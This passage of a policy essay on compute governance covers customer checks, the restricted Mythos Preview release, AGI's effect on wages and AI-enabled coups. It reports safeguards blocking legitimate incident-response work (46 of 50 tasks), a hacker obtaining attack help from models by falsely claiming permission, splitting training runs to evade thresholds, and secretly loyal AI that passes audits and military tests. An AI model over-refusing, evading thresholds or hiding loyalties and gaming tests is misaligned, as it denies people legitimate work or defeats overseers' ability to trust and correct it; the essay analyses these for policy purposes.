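AI model companies can watch for sudden changes in a customer's behavior, as card issuers do. A translation business that starts probing government networks should attract attention. A company that rents out bare machines has less information about what its customers are doing, but it would notice an unexpected jump in spending, and low default spending caps would limit the damage.

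Resellers cause a similar problem without any theft. They buy access in their own name and sell it on, so the provider knows who the reseller is but not who the users are. Some resellers are frauds. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that actually came from another company's model, while stealing its customers' real Anthropic accounts to sell to other resellers. This market exists because people want access that is cheaper or less closely supervised than what the developers offer, and customer checks probably add to the demand.

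Some companies also resell access to chips. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. The November rule tries to deal with this by basing its restrictions on the final customer's ultimate parent, regardless of any intermediary. Intermediaries still make the rule much harder to enforce, because somebody has to find out who the final customer is. Tan says anonymous shell companies are one obstacle, and cites findings by the US Government Accountability Office that BIS is already stretched thin checking on physical chips. Cloud providers would have to do most of the checking, and they lose money whenever they turn a customer away.

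Tight control over a small number of users can work better. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracked wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It stole several AI companies' keys from a vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes but never reached the model. One group's failure doesn't prove that such a restriction is secure, but it is easier to vouch for a few hundred selected users than for millions of customers who signed up with a credit card.

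### Private chips and training spread over many sites

Cloud providers' checks don't cover people who own their chips. The checks can't stop the smallest jobs, because a second-hand server or a gaming card is enough to run them. A moderately rich organisation could also buy a larger private cluster. At an assumed $30,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $23 million, and by Sastry and colleagues' power figures they draw just under a megawatt before cooling, which an ordinary industrial building can supply. To cover these owners, governments would have to make chip sellers check their customers as well, and keep track of chips that change hands later.

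A developer can also avoid detection by renting from several providers at once. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 3,250 H100s. If the developer rented 650 from each of five providers, it would stay below the threshold of 758 H100s at each one.

Until recently this was impractical for training. In the usual method, all the chips exchange results after every small step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each, each exchange is about 20 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

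Newer methods let each site train alone for a while before the sites combine their results. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) showed in *DiLoCo* that eight groups of machines could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though only with small models. If the sites in the example exchange results once every 500 steps, the waiting time falls to about a third of a second per step. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. That training run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold, but it is already two years old.

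The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Five unrelated data centres may not fit that description, even if they share a customer that sends an update between them every few hours. BIS could still change the definition, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

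Few criminals need to split up a training run, because they can download a model that someone else has trained. Splitting is more useful to a company or a government that wants to build a powerful model without anyone noticing. A regulator could only detect it if the providers reported even medium-sized customers to a common register, and if the regulator recognised that five customers with different names were the same one. If one of the five providers is in a country that doesn't take part, the regulator sees only 2,600 of the 3,250 chips.

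## Is a delay of months worth having?

Thresholds, chip controls and customer checks can't permanently stop a capability from spreading. Supporters can accept this and still defend these controls, because a delay is useful if people use it to build defences. For example, a criminal who gets a model that can find a flaw in a web browser can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has already installed the fix.

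Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a new capability, and attackers get it L months after defenders do. Society is then exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is at least D. A compute rule that adds c months to L removes at most c months of exposure, and none if defenders would have been ready anyway.

The table uses a delay of 4 months, the low end of AISI's estimate for hacking, and generously assumes that a compute rule doubles it. The first preparation time is based on the software industry's custom of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, so that users can update first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this custom. The other preparation times are only illustrations.

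| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a 4-month delay | Exposure with an 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software whose users update quickly | 3 months | None | None |
| Patching software that each hospital must test first | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Preparing for new biological threats | 3 years | 32 months | 28 months |
| Replacing old industrial control systems | 5 years | 56 months | 52 months |

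The extra delay makes the most difference in the second row, where defenders almost finish in time. Power stations and waterworks can run the same control equipment for decades, and their operators often can't stop it for an update, so four more months hardly matter. Biological defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks, also take years to build. A four-month delay is plausible for biology too. The Next Web reported that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the risky ones.

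In the model, defenders start work on the day the capability appears. If they instead wait three months for proof that it matters, they lose three months of the delay. They also need access to the capability, or at least a good idea of what it can do.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something close to this in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some organisations in power, water and healthcare, according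 to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

How long this kept attackers behind depends on the skill. Open models were soon good at finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which even small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had published. GLM-5.2, released on 13 June, performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted bug-finding, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview had a larger lead in that skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure it and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

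GLM-5.3 could build such attacks in August, and Z.ai planned to publish its weights late that month, so L was a little under five months. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but the first open one took less than three.

Defenders found many flaws in that time, but some were much better than others at fixing them. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Large organisations with their own engineers did well, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic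 to report flaws more slowly.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, the record gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

VulnCheck, a security company, is too harsh when it says this looks like "a staggering failure", because the record leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own code. The record also seems to miss open-source fixes, since VulnCheck's search found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record marks as fixed.

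Even the higher count means slow progress. If all 442 flaws have been fixed, that is about 63 a month. In May, Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which would take more than five years to fix at that pace. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but nobody has started on most of them. For the defenders of open-source software, D is therefore closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Maintainers can reduce the danger faster than this pace suggests by fixing the worst flaws first.

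It is hard to say how much harm the delay prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and doubts that the rest were much use to them. But attackers are less likely to exploit a flaw that defenders fixed before anyone else knew about it, so the number would be low even if the programme had worked.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. His evidence was that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because by then defenders had had nearly five months with Mythos Preview. A wave of critical vulnerabilities called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by his view but is nervous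 about it. He still expects a difficult period of adjustment rather than a disaster.

### Who caused the delay?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public by choice, not because of a compute rule. It said that neither it nor any other company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Z.ai also chose to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

American chip controls may have slowed Z.ai, but there is no good estimate of how much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 instead of training a new model from scratch, so the controls may have mattered little for that last step.

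The US government did restrict two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had given only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the flaws found using this method were minor, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. Eleven days later the administration was still debating how to release the models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

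The order relied on export-control law, but it regulated access to finished models rather than chips. It took effect within hours, while a chip control can take years to affect what a rival is able to train. But it also cut off defenders along with everyone else.

Compute rules could still support staged releases. A law might require any developer above a training-compute threshold to give defenders a new model some months before releasing it to the public. The threshold would determine which companies have to wait, but the delay would come from the release requirement, and a foreign developer could ignore both.

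### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on delay. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, with resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm no matter who has those capabilities. They think nonproliferation is very hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure at any one of them does more damage. They would rather put defences where attacks happen, for example in email filters that catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. In the exposure model, this means reducing D instead of increasing L.

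Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a similar conclusion from a real case, calling keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". A hacker in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He got that help mostly by claiming that he had permission to test the companies' security, and the two models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren points out that a model often can't distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent.

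The case is good evidence against relying on refusals but weaker evidence against restricting access. Anyone could pay to use those two models, whereas Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview.

Restrictions can also slow down defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' services, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records to another company.

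Hugging Face doesn't present this as an argument against safeguards, even though its business is hosting open models. It advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. In October Anthropic introduced a level of access for defensive work, including incident response. In a test of that level with Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards still blocked 46 of 50 tasks, according to The Hacker News. At the level for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, so the tasks probably involved attacking systems, and an incident responder might meet fewer refusals. Still, a restriction that delays attackers by four months and defenders by five would increase exposure by a month.

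The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms happen too fast for society to adapt. Companies can improve their filters after the first hundred phishing campaigns, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone can adapt. In such cases, even a short delay could be valuable. Suppose that, while society is exposed, there is a 0.1% chance each month of an attack that kills a million people. Cutting the exposure by just an eighth, from 32 months to 28, would prevent about 4,000 deaths on average.

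This is a strong argument for delay where defences take years to build and a single attack could be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that compute controls can provide the delay. They are poorly suited to biology, because getting advice from a model takes hardly any compute and specialised biological models can be small. The argument also depends on society being ready after three years, and if nobody builds the defences, the delay only postpones the risk.

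### Measures nearer the harm

Faster patching works against every attacker, whichever model they use. If Mozilla delivered its fixes to users sooner after publishing them, attackers would have less time to build attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox.

Open-source projects are short of people who can check reports and write fixes. In April Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, but donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use can help with patches as well as discovery, but somebody still has to review the patches. Companies that repair their own code move much faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Paying more maintainers would probably shorten D for open-source projects by more than any plausible compute rule would lengthen L.

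Patching helps less with old industrial equipment, but its owners can make it safer without replacing it all, by disconnecting it from the internet or requiring a second proof of identity at login. If these measures took six months and worked as well as replacement, a 4-month delay would leave two months of exposure instead of 56. In practice they would protect less well, but doubling the delay without them would shorten exposure by only four months.

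In biology, the nearest equivalent is DNA-synthesis screening. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order synthetic DNA from a supplier. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works whether the buyer got the plan from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

Screening DNA orders also has weaknesses. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so the rules have to cover nearly all suppliers. A skilled group might make its own DNA, split an order among several suppliers, or use a biological model to design a sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the screening list. Legitimate researchers also face delays and questions. Still, a supplier has a fair chance of noticing an order for part of a dangerous virus, while a cloud provider has almost no chance of noticing the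 hour of chip time used to plan the attack.

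## If aligned AI replaces labour, does power go to whoever owns the compute?

Power can also concentrate gradually and legally, through ordinary decisions about hiring and investment. If aligned AI takes over most paid work, income may move from workers to the owners of the machines, who may gain political influence as a result. Whether compute governance can limit this depends on whether the gains go to the owners of compute, and whether rules about chips would change that.

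### A ceiling on wages

Suppose an AI system needs k chip-hours to do what a worker does in an hour, and a chip-hour costs p. An employer can buy the work for k × p, so that eventually becomes a ceiling on the worker's hourly wage. The ceiling applies only where AI does the job as well as a person and neither customers nor the law requires a human. Firms need time to reorganise, so a wage may stay above the ceiling for some years.

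In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper earns $25 an hour, and AI needs 10 chip-hours, at $3 each, to do an hour of her work. The ceiling on her wage is $30, so she keeps her job. If the price of a chip-hour falls in line with Epoch AI's estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 49% a year, the ceiling drops to $20 after one year and $9 after three. If better algorithms also cut k, the number of chip-hours needed per hour of work, to a third of its previous value each year, the ceiling drops to $6.70 after one year and 34 cents after three.

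Wages might not fall to almost nothing for everyone. The price of compute may stop falling, and people who can earn almost nothing from employers might work for each other instead. Economists disagree about how well this would protect wages.

### What happens to labour's share of income

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long-run economy, assuming that AGI lets compute do every kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science or defending the country, has to increase for the economy to keep growing. If its quantity stayed fixed while everything else grew, its value would rise without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, court judgments and academic economics.

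AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. If people alone did one part, that part would stay the same size while compute expanded the rest, and it would soon become profitable to shift some compute to it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its wages can't keep rising forever, because a firm would switch to AI once a worker cost more than the compute needed to do the same work.

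If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes Y = A × (Q + H), where Q is society's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them, which is the k × p ceiling with p equal to A. In this model p can't fall below A, because a spare unit of compute can always be used to produce that much. Wages therefore level off while compute keeps growing, and labour's share of income, H ÷ (Q + H), shrinks towards zero.

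The formula gives a rough idea of how much compute this would take. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The table assumes four billion workers and an AI that can already do every job. The first row uses the agent from the earlier example, ten of which can run on one H100. The other rows use Restrepo's range for the human brain, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the H100's top speed of about 10¹⁵. The last column assumes that the total grows 2.5-fold a year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown at that rate since 2024.

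| H100s needed to replace one worker | Labour's share with 20 million H100s | Growth in compute before the share falls to half | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 20-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 99.5% | 200-fold | 5.8 years |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 200,000-fold | 13.3 years |

These figures are crude. Chips can work all week and people can't, which would shorten the times, but AI can't yet do every job, which would lengthen them. Still, the calculation suggests that labour could keep most of the income for some years after AGI arrives, because there aren't enough chips to replace everyone. It also shows that labour's share falls sooner if AI is more efficient, because replacing a worker then takes less compute.

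Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so their labour must still be worth at least that much. He grants that the argument fails if the zone needs scarce resources besides labour. For example, the zone may not be able to feed itself if an AI company will pay more for a field than a farmer can earn from it.

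Korinek and Suh reach a bleaker result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank the elementary tasks in human work by how much compute a machine needs for each, and assume that machines can do more demanding tasks over time. If enough tasks always remain that machines can't do, wages can rise forever. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years or within five. Wages collapse as that point approaches, even though the economy grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages crash, then recover once enough new capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

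The two models probably give different results because workers in Korinek and Suh's model also need capital. Once capital can do every task without workers, its owners can earn more elsewhere, so people in a zone without AI couldn't afford the equipment they used to rent. Needing capital seems closer to real life, where hardly anyone earns a living without land, energy or tools. Even if Restrepo is right about total wages, some workers can lose badly. In his model, a group's wages drop at once when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

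### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

One essential task that machines can't do would be enough to stop compute owners from taking all the income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, which has often been harder to automate than office work. It combines cognitive and physical work in a standard production function, in which physical work has an exponent of β. If people alone can do some essential physical task, labour keeps a share β of income (30% if β is 0.3) however much compute there is. This is a good reason to watch robotics as well as chatbots, since workers would keep that share only until robots could do the task.

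*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed because the bottleneck will be their capacity to verify what AI has done. This is less convincing if alignment is easy, because AI would need less checking. Someone would still have to decide what to ask for and accept legal liability, but that might employ few people. Society could also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

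The most widely debated version of the argument concerns capital in general. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines were of little use without more people to operate them. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that can operate those machines would remove that limit, and capital's share would rise towards 100%.

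Capital is much less evenly spread than wages. Trammell and Patel measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own. For many others, the main asset is a house, which can't be used to make chips or robots.

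Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share goes to zero only if capital keeps accumulating forever. Fast progress makes endless accumulation harder, because this year's chips soon become obsolete. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3% for waiting, it has to earn 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

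Albrecht is right that a labour share of exactly zero requires extreme assumptions. But it hardly matters for the question of power whether capital's share ends up at 80% or 100%, since either would be an enormous change. Zvi objects in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume the world will go on supporting humanity at all. If alignment is easy, much of that assumption holds.

### From income to political power

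A falling labour share doesn't by itself end democracy. Pensioners do little paid work and live largely on transfers, yet politicians court them because they vote. The argument that workers would lose power as well as income must also assume that rulers listen to people largely because they need them.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if aligned AI replaces labour, power goes to whoever owns the compute. The essay series is named after the "resource curse" that supposedly afflicts oil-rich countries. A government that builds schools can now expect to collect more tax later, and a company that offers paid family leave can expect to keep better staff. If both can get the same work from AI, they lose these reasons to invest in ordinary people. Drago and Laine compare such governments and companies to rentier states, which get most of their income from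 natural resources rather than from their people's work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other institutions, without assuming that AGI arrives suddenly or that AI is hostile. Citizens can put pressure on a state by striking, refusing to pay taxes or refusing to fire on a crowd, because the state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over all three roles, citizens may keep the right to vote but have no way to enforce the result. Alignment doesn't help here, because a robot soldier that does what its operator wants won't refuse an order.

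*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a weakness, because a slow process gives voters time to notice it and change the law while they still have leverage. They might not do so, though, since each step might also make goods cheaper.

Oil states offer some evidence about whether governments that don't need their people's taxes stop listening to them. Norway is the usual counterexample, but it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes wages and consumption. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, which are often compared, differ in too many ways to show what resource wealth does. The objection is fair, and it is a reason for both sides to be less confident in arguments based on the resource curse.

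Kuwait is a harder test, because oil provided 93% of government revenue in 2007/8, up from 89% four years earlier. According to rentier state theory, Kuwait should have been becoming more autocratic, but the Carnegie Endowment (2008) found that its politics contradicted this. Kuwait then had an elected assembly that could challenge ministers. In May 2024, however, the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended elections for up to four years. Oil wealth evidently didn't prevent Kuwait from having an active parliament, but the parliament couldn't stop the emir from dissolving it.

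These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it comes. AI could be worse than oil, though, because it could let a state stop needing people altogether. Every oil state still depends on human soldiers, police and officials, so these cases can't show what would happen then.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that "real power" can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread destructive ability widely. They hope society can find a safer way to share power, much as people took up gyms when work stopped keeping them fit. But controls on misuse are meant to take away the public's ability to do damage, which makes it an uncomfortable thing to rely on. If those controls succeed, citizens will need another source of leverage.

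### Is compute the asset that matters?

Even if power follows ownership, the owners of chips may not gain the most. Korinek and Suh expect that compute could earn very high returns at first, but might eventually earn no more than other capital. The extra profits would then go to whoever owned something that remained scarce.

Energy is an obvious candidate. By the power figures used earlier, an H100 and its server draw about 1.25 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 12.5 cents an hour, or about 4% of a $3 hourly rental price. If the rental price fell to 30 cents and nothing else changed, electricity would make up more than 40% of it. More efficient chips would delay this, but power station owners generally become more important as chips get cheaper.

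Land and minerals could matter for the same reason. Trammell and Patel estimate that around 5% of world income goes to natural resources, with few signs of a rise. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if people ever fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource such as land could stop growth and make wages collapse. Data matters less because it can be copied, though a company with exclusive records of how factories fail, for example, could charge a lot for them.

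Legal authority may outweigh all of these, at least in the short run. The US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect within hours, although the government owned neither the models nor the chips. Owners of compute have power only as long as a state protects their property, unless they become strong enough to ignore the state or rich enough to control it.

### Who owns AI compute now

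At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the top American owners alone. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Looking at location rather than ownership, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

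The companies that develop the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
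| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the 20 million in existence. Epoch AI similarly estimates that these developers together probably used less than half of the compute in operation. The rest went to other cloud customers and to uses such as choosing which ads to show people. Epoch AI expects the developers' share to grow.

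A developer that rents compute depends on its provider, but the provider also depends on a few very large customers. Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes how large technology companies also own growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. These stakes don't give the companies control, but they do give the owners of chips a share in the success of the developers who rent them.

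Owning compute isn't yet a sure source of income. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that Amazon's cloud division made about $18 billion in operating income on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Amazon as a whole had negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, because it was spending so much on new capacity.

A company that owns compute has to keep buying more to maintain its share. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a company that owns 25% of it and buys nothing will have 10% after one year and 4% after two, even if none of its chips wear out. Compute is therefore a worse basis for lasting power than land. Whoever can keep raising money for the next generation of chips will have the lasting advantage, and that may well be the companies that already own the most compute.

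Shareholders do not all have equal power. Millions of people own a little of Meta through pension funds, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. Spreading shares more widely would spread the income from compute without necessarily changing who decides how the compute is used.

### What compute governance could change

Training-compute thresholds and customer checks don't change who owns the compute. Google could report every large training run, evaluate every model and identify every cloud customer, and it would still own a quarter of the world's AI compute. A separate question is whether such rules help the largest companies by burdening their competitors.

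Export controls affect how much compute each country owns, rather than who owns it within a country. They could matter more after full automation than they do now. Poor countries have often caught up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this stops working when machines no longer need workers, and that countries' relative incomes then stay roughly proportional to the capital they start with. A country that couldn't buy chips during the transition might therefore stay behind permanently.

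A government would need taxes or some form of shared ownership to change who benefits within its country. Compute is easy to count, so the reporting rules that regulators want for safety could also help tax collectors. Fortune (2026) reports that the billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban have raised ideas including taxes on tokens and compute, while Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for wealth taxes.

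A tax of $1 per H100-hour on all 20 million H100-equivalents would raise about $175 billion a year if owners kept every chip. The tax would be steep, at a third of the assumed rental price, but would raise only about $22 a year per person worldwide. It would also raise the wage ceiling. If employers paid the whole tax, the bookkeeper's ceiling would be $40 instead of $30 at first, and $19 instead of $9 after three years of falling chip prices. She would lose her job later, but a hospital that used AI to read scans would also pay more. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers significant gains but gives up a growing fraction of output.

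Albrecht argues that taxing capital would mostly hurt workers. If investors insist on a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn enough to provide it, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. This objection is serious while AI still makes many workers more productive, but much weaker once AI has replaced most of them, because they have few wages left to lose. The tax would still slow growth. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth and favour a progressive tax on all capital, which would also fall on owners of power stations and robots.

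They see a bigger problem in getting owners to pay, because a company can build its next data centre in a country without the tax. Suppose an owner has equal capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the owner will have twice as much capital in that country as in the other after somewhat under a decade. If capital earns 100%, as it might in a fully automated economy, this takes at most a year. They therefore want international coordination, but expect it to become harder, because a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

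Redistribution might not need to take much. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the rapidly rising output. If the economy grew tenfold, 5% of its output would then equal half of what it produced before. This could prevent poverty without changing who holds power, since people who live on a government payment depend on the government to keep paying it.

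Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns broadly. Public ownership would prevent a few companies from collecting all the income. But a government that owned most of the compute would have a large income that didn't come from taxing its citizens, which is the position that worries Drago and Laine. Giving the compute to citizens directly would be safer.

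Suppose the United States reserved 20% of the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents on its territory for its 340 million people. Each person would get about 74 chip-hours a year, worth $220 at $3 per hour. They could use the hours themselves, pool them in a co-operative or sell them. Alaska does something similar with oil money, which funds a yearly dividend to residents through a state fund. If people could sell their rights permanently, many of the poorest probably would, and ownership would concentrate again. Letting people sell only one year's allowance at a time would avoid this.

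Allowances would still give citizens less leverage than labour does today. A general strike can stop an economy, but withholding a fifth of the compute would only slow it, and a hostile legislature could cancel the allowance. Norway's experience suggests setting up such rights before the windfall arrives. If it takes several years to make enough chips to replace most workers, workers will have that long to demand a share while employers and governments still need them.

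## Could visibility into compute expose a private seizure of power?

Workers will have some bargaining power as long as employers and governments need them. But a coup could end an elected government long before AI takes most jobs, and AI may let very few people carry one out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A coup normally needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions. The report argues that AI could remove this protection once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, planning and hacking. It identifies three risk factors.

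One is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, while an AI trained to obey the head of its organisation may do neither. Forethought doesn't expect such obedience by default, because many people will press for AI that follows the law. But a leader can argue that legal and ethical checks slow the work down, and in an emergency an organisation can deploy a system before anyone decides what it should do when its orders conflict with the law.

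Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system is built with a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The system works normally for its apparent owner while advancing someone else's interests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* doubts that "loyalty" fits language models, which lack a person's continuity. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, avoid this problem with a statistical definition, under which a model is secretly loyal if some private condition makes it measurably more likely to produce outputs that favour a particular person.

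The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never release the most dangerous capabilities. An executive could demand to use these without monitoring, perhaps citing productivity. If many people had the same capabilities, they could keep one another in check.

Forethought thinks AI-enabled coups are a danger whether alignment is hard or easy, but easy alignment probably makes secret loyalties simpler to build. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that plotters have an alignment problem too. A model trained to favour one dictator on one subject might learn to support dictators in general, which would expose the plot. Plotters don't have to worry about this if AI systems reliably learn what their trainers intend.

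### The route through a company

Heads of government could exploit the same risk factors, but company executives are better placed to make AI models secretly loyal to themselves, because their own staff and systems train the models. In Forethought's main company scenario, a chief executive replaces the engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation makes its successors loyal to him too. Eventually the army buys robots or drones that run on the company's AI. The army tests them carefully, but by then the loyalty is generations old, and the systems can put a lot of effort into passing the tests.

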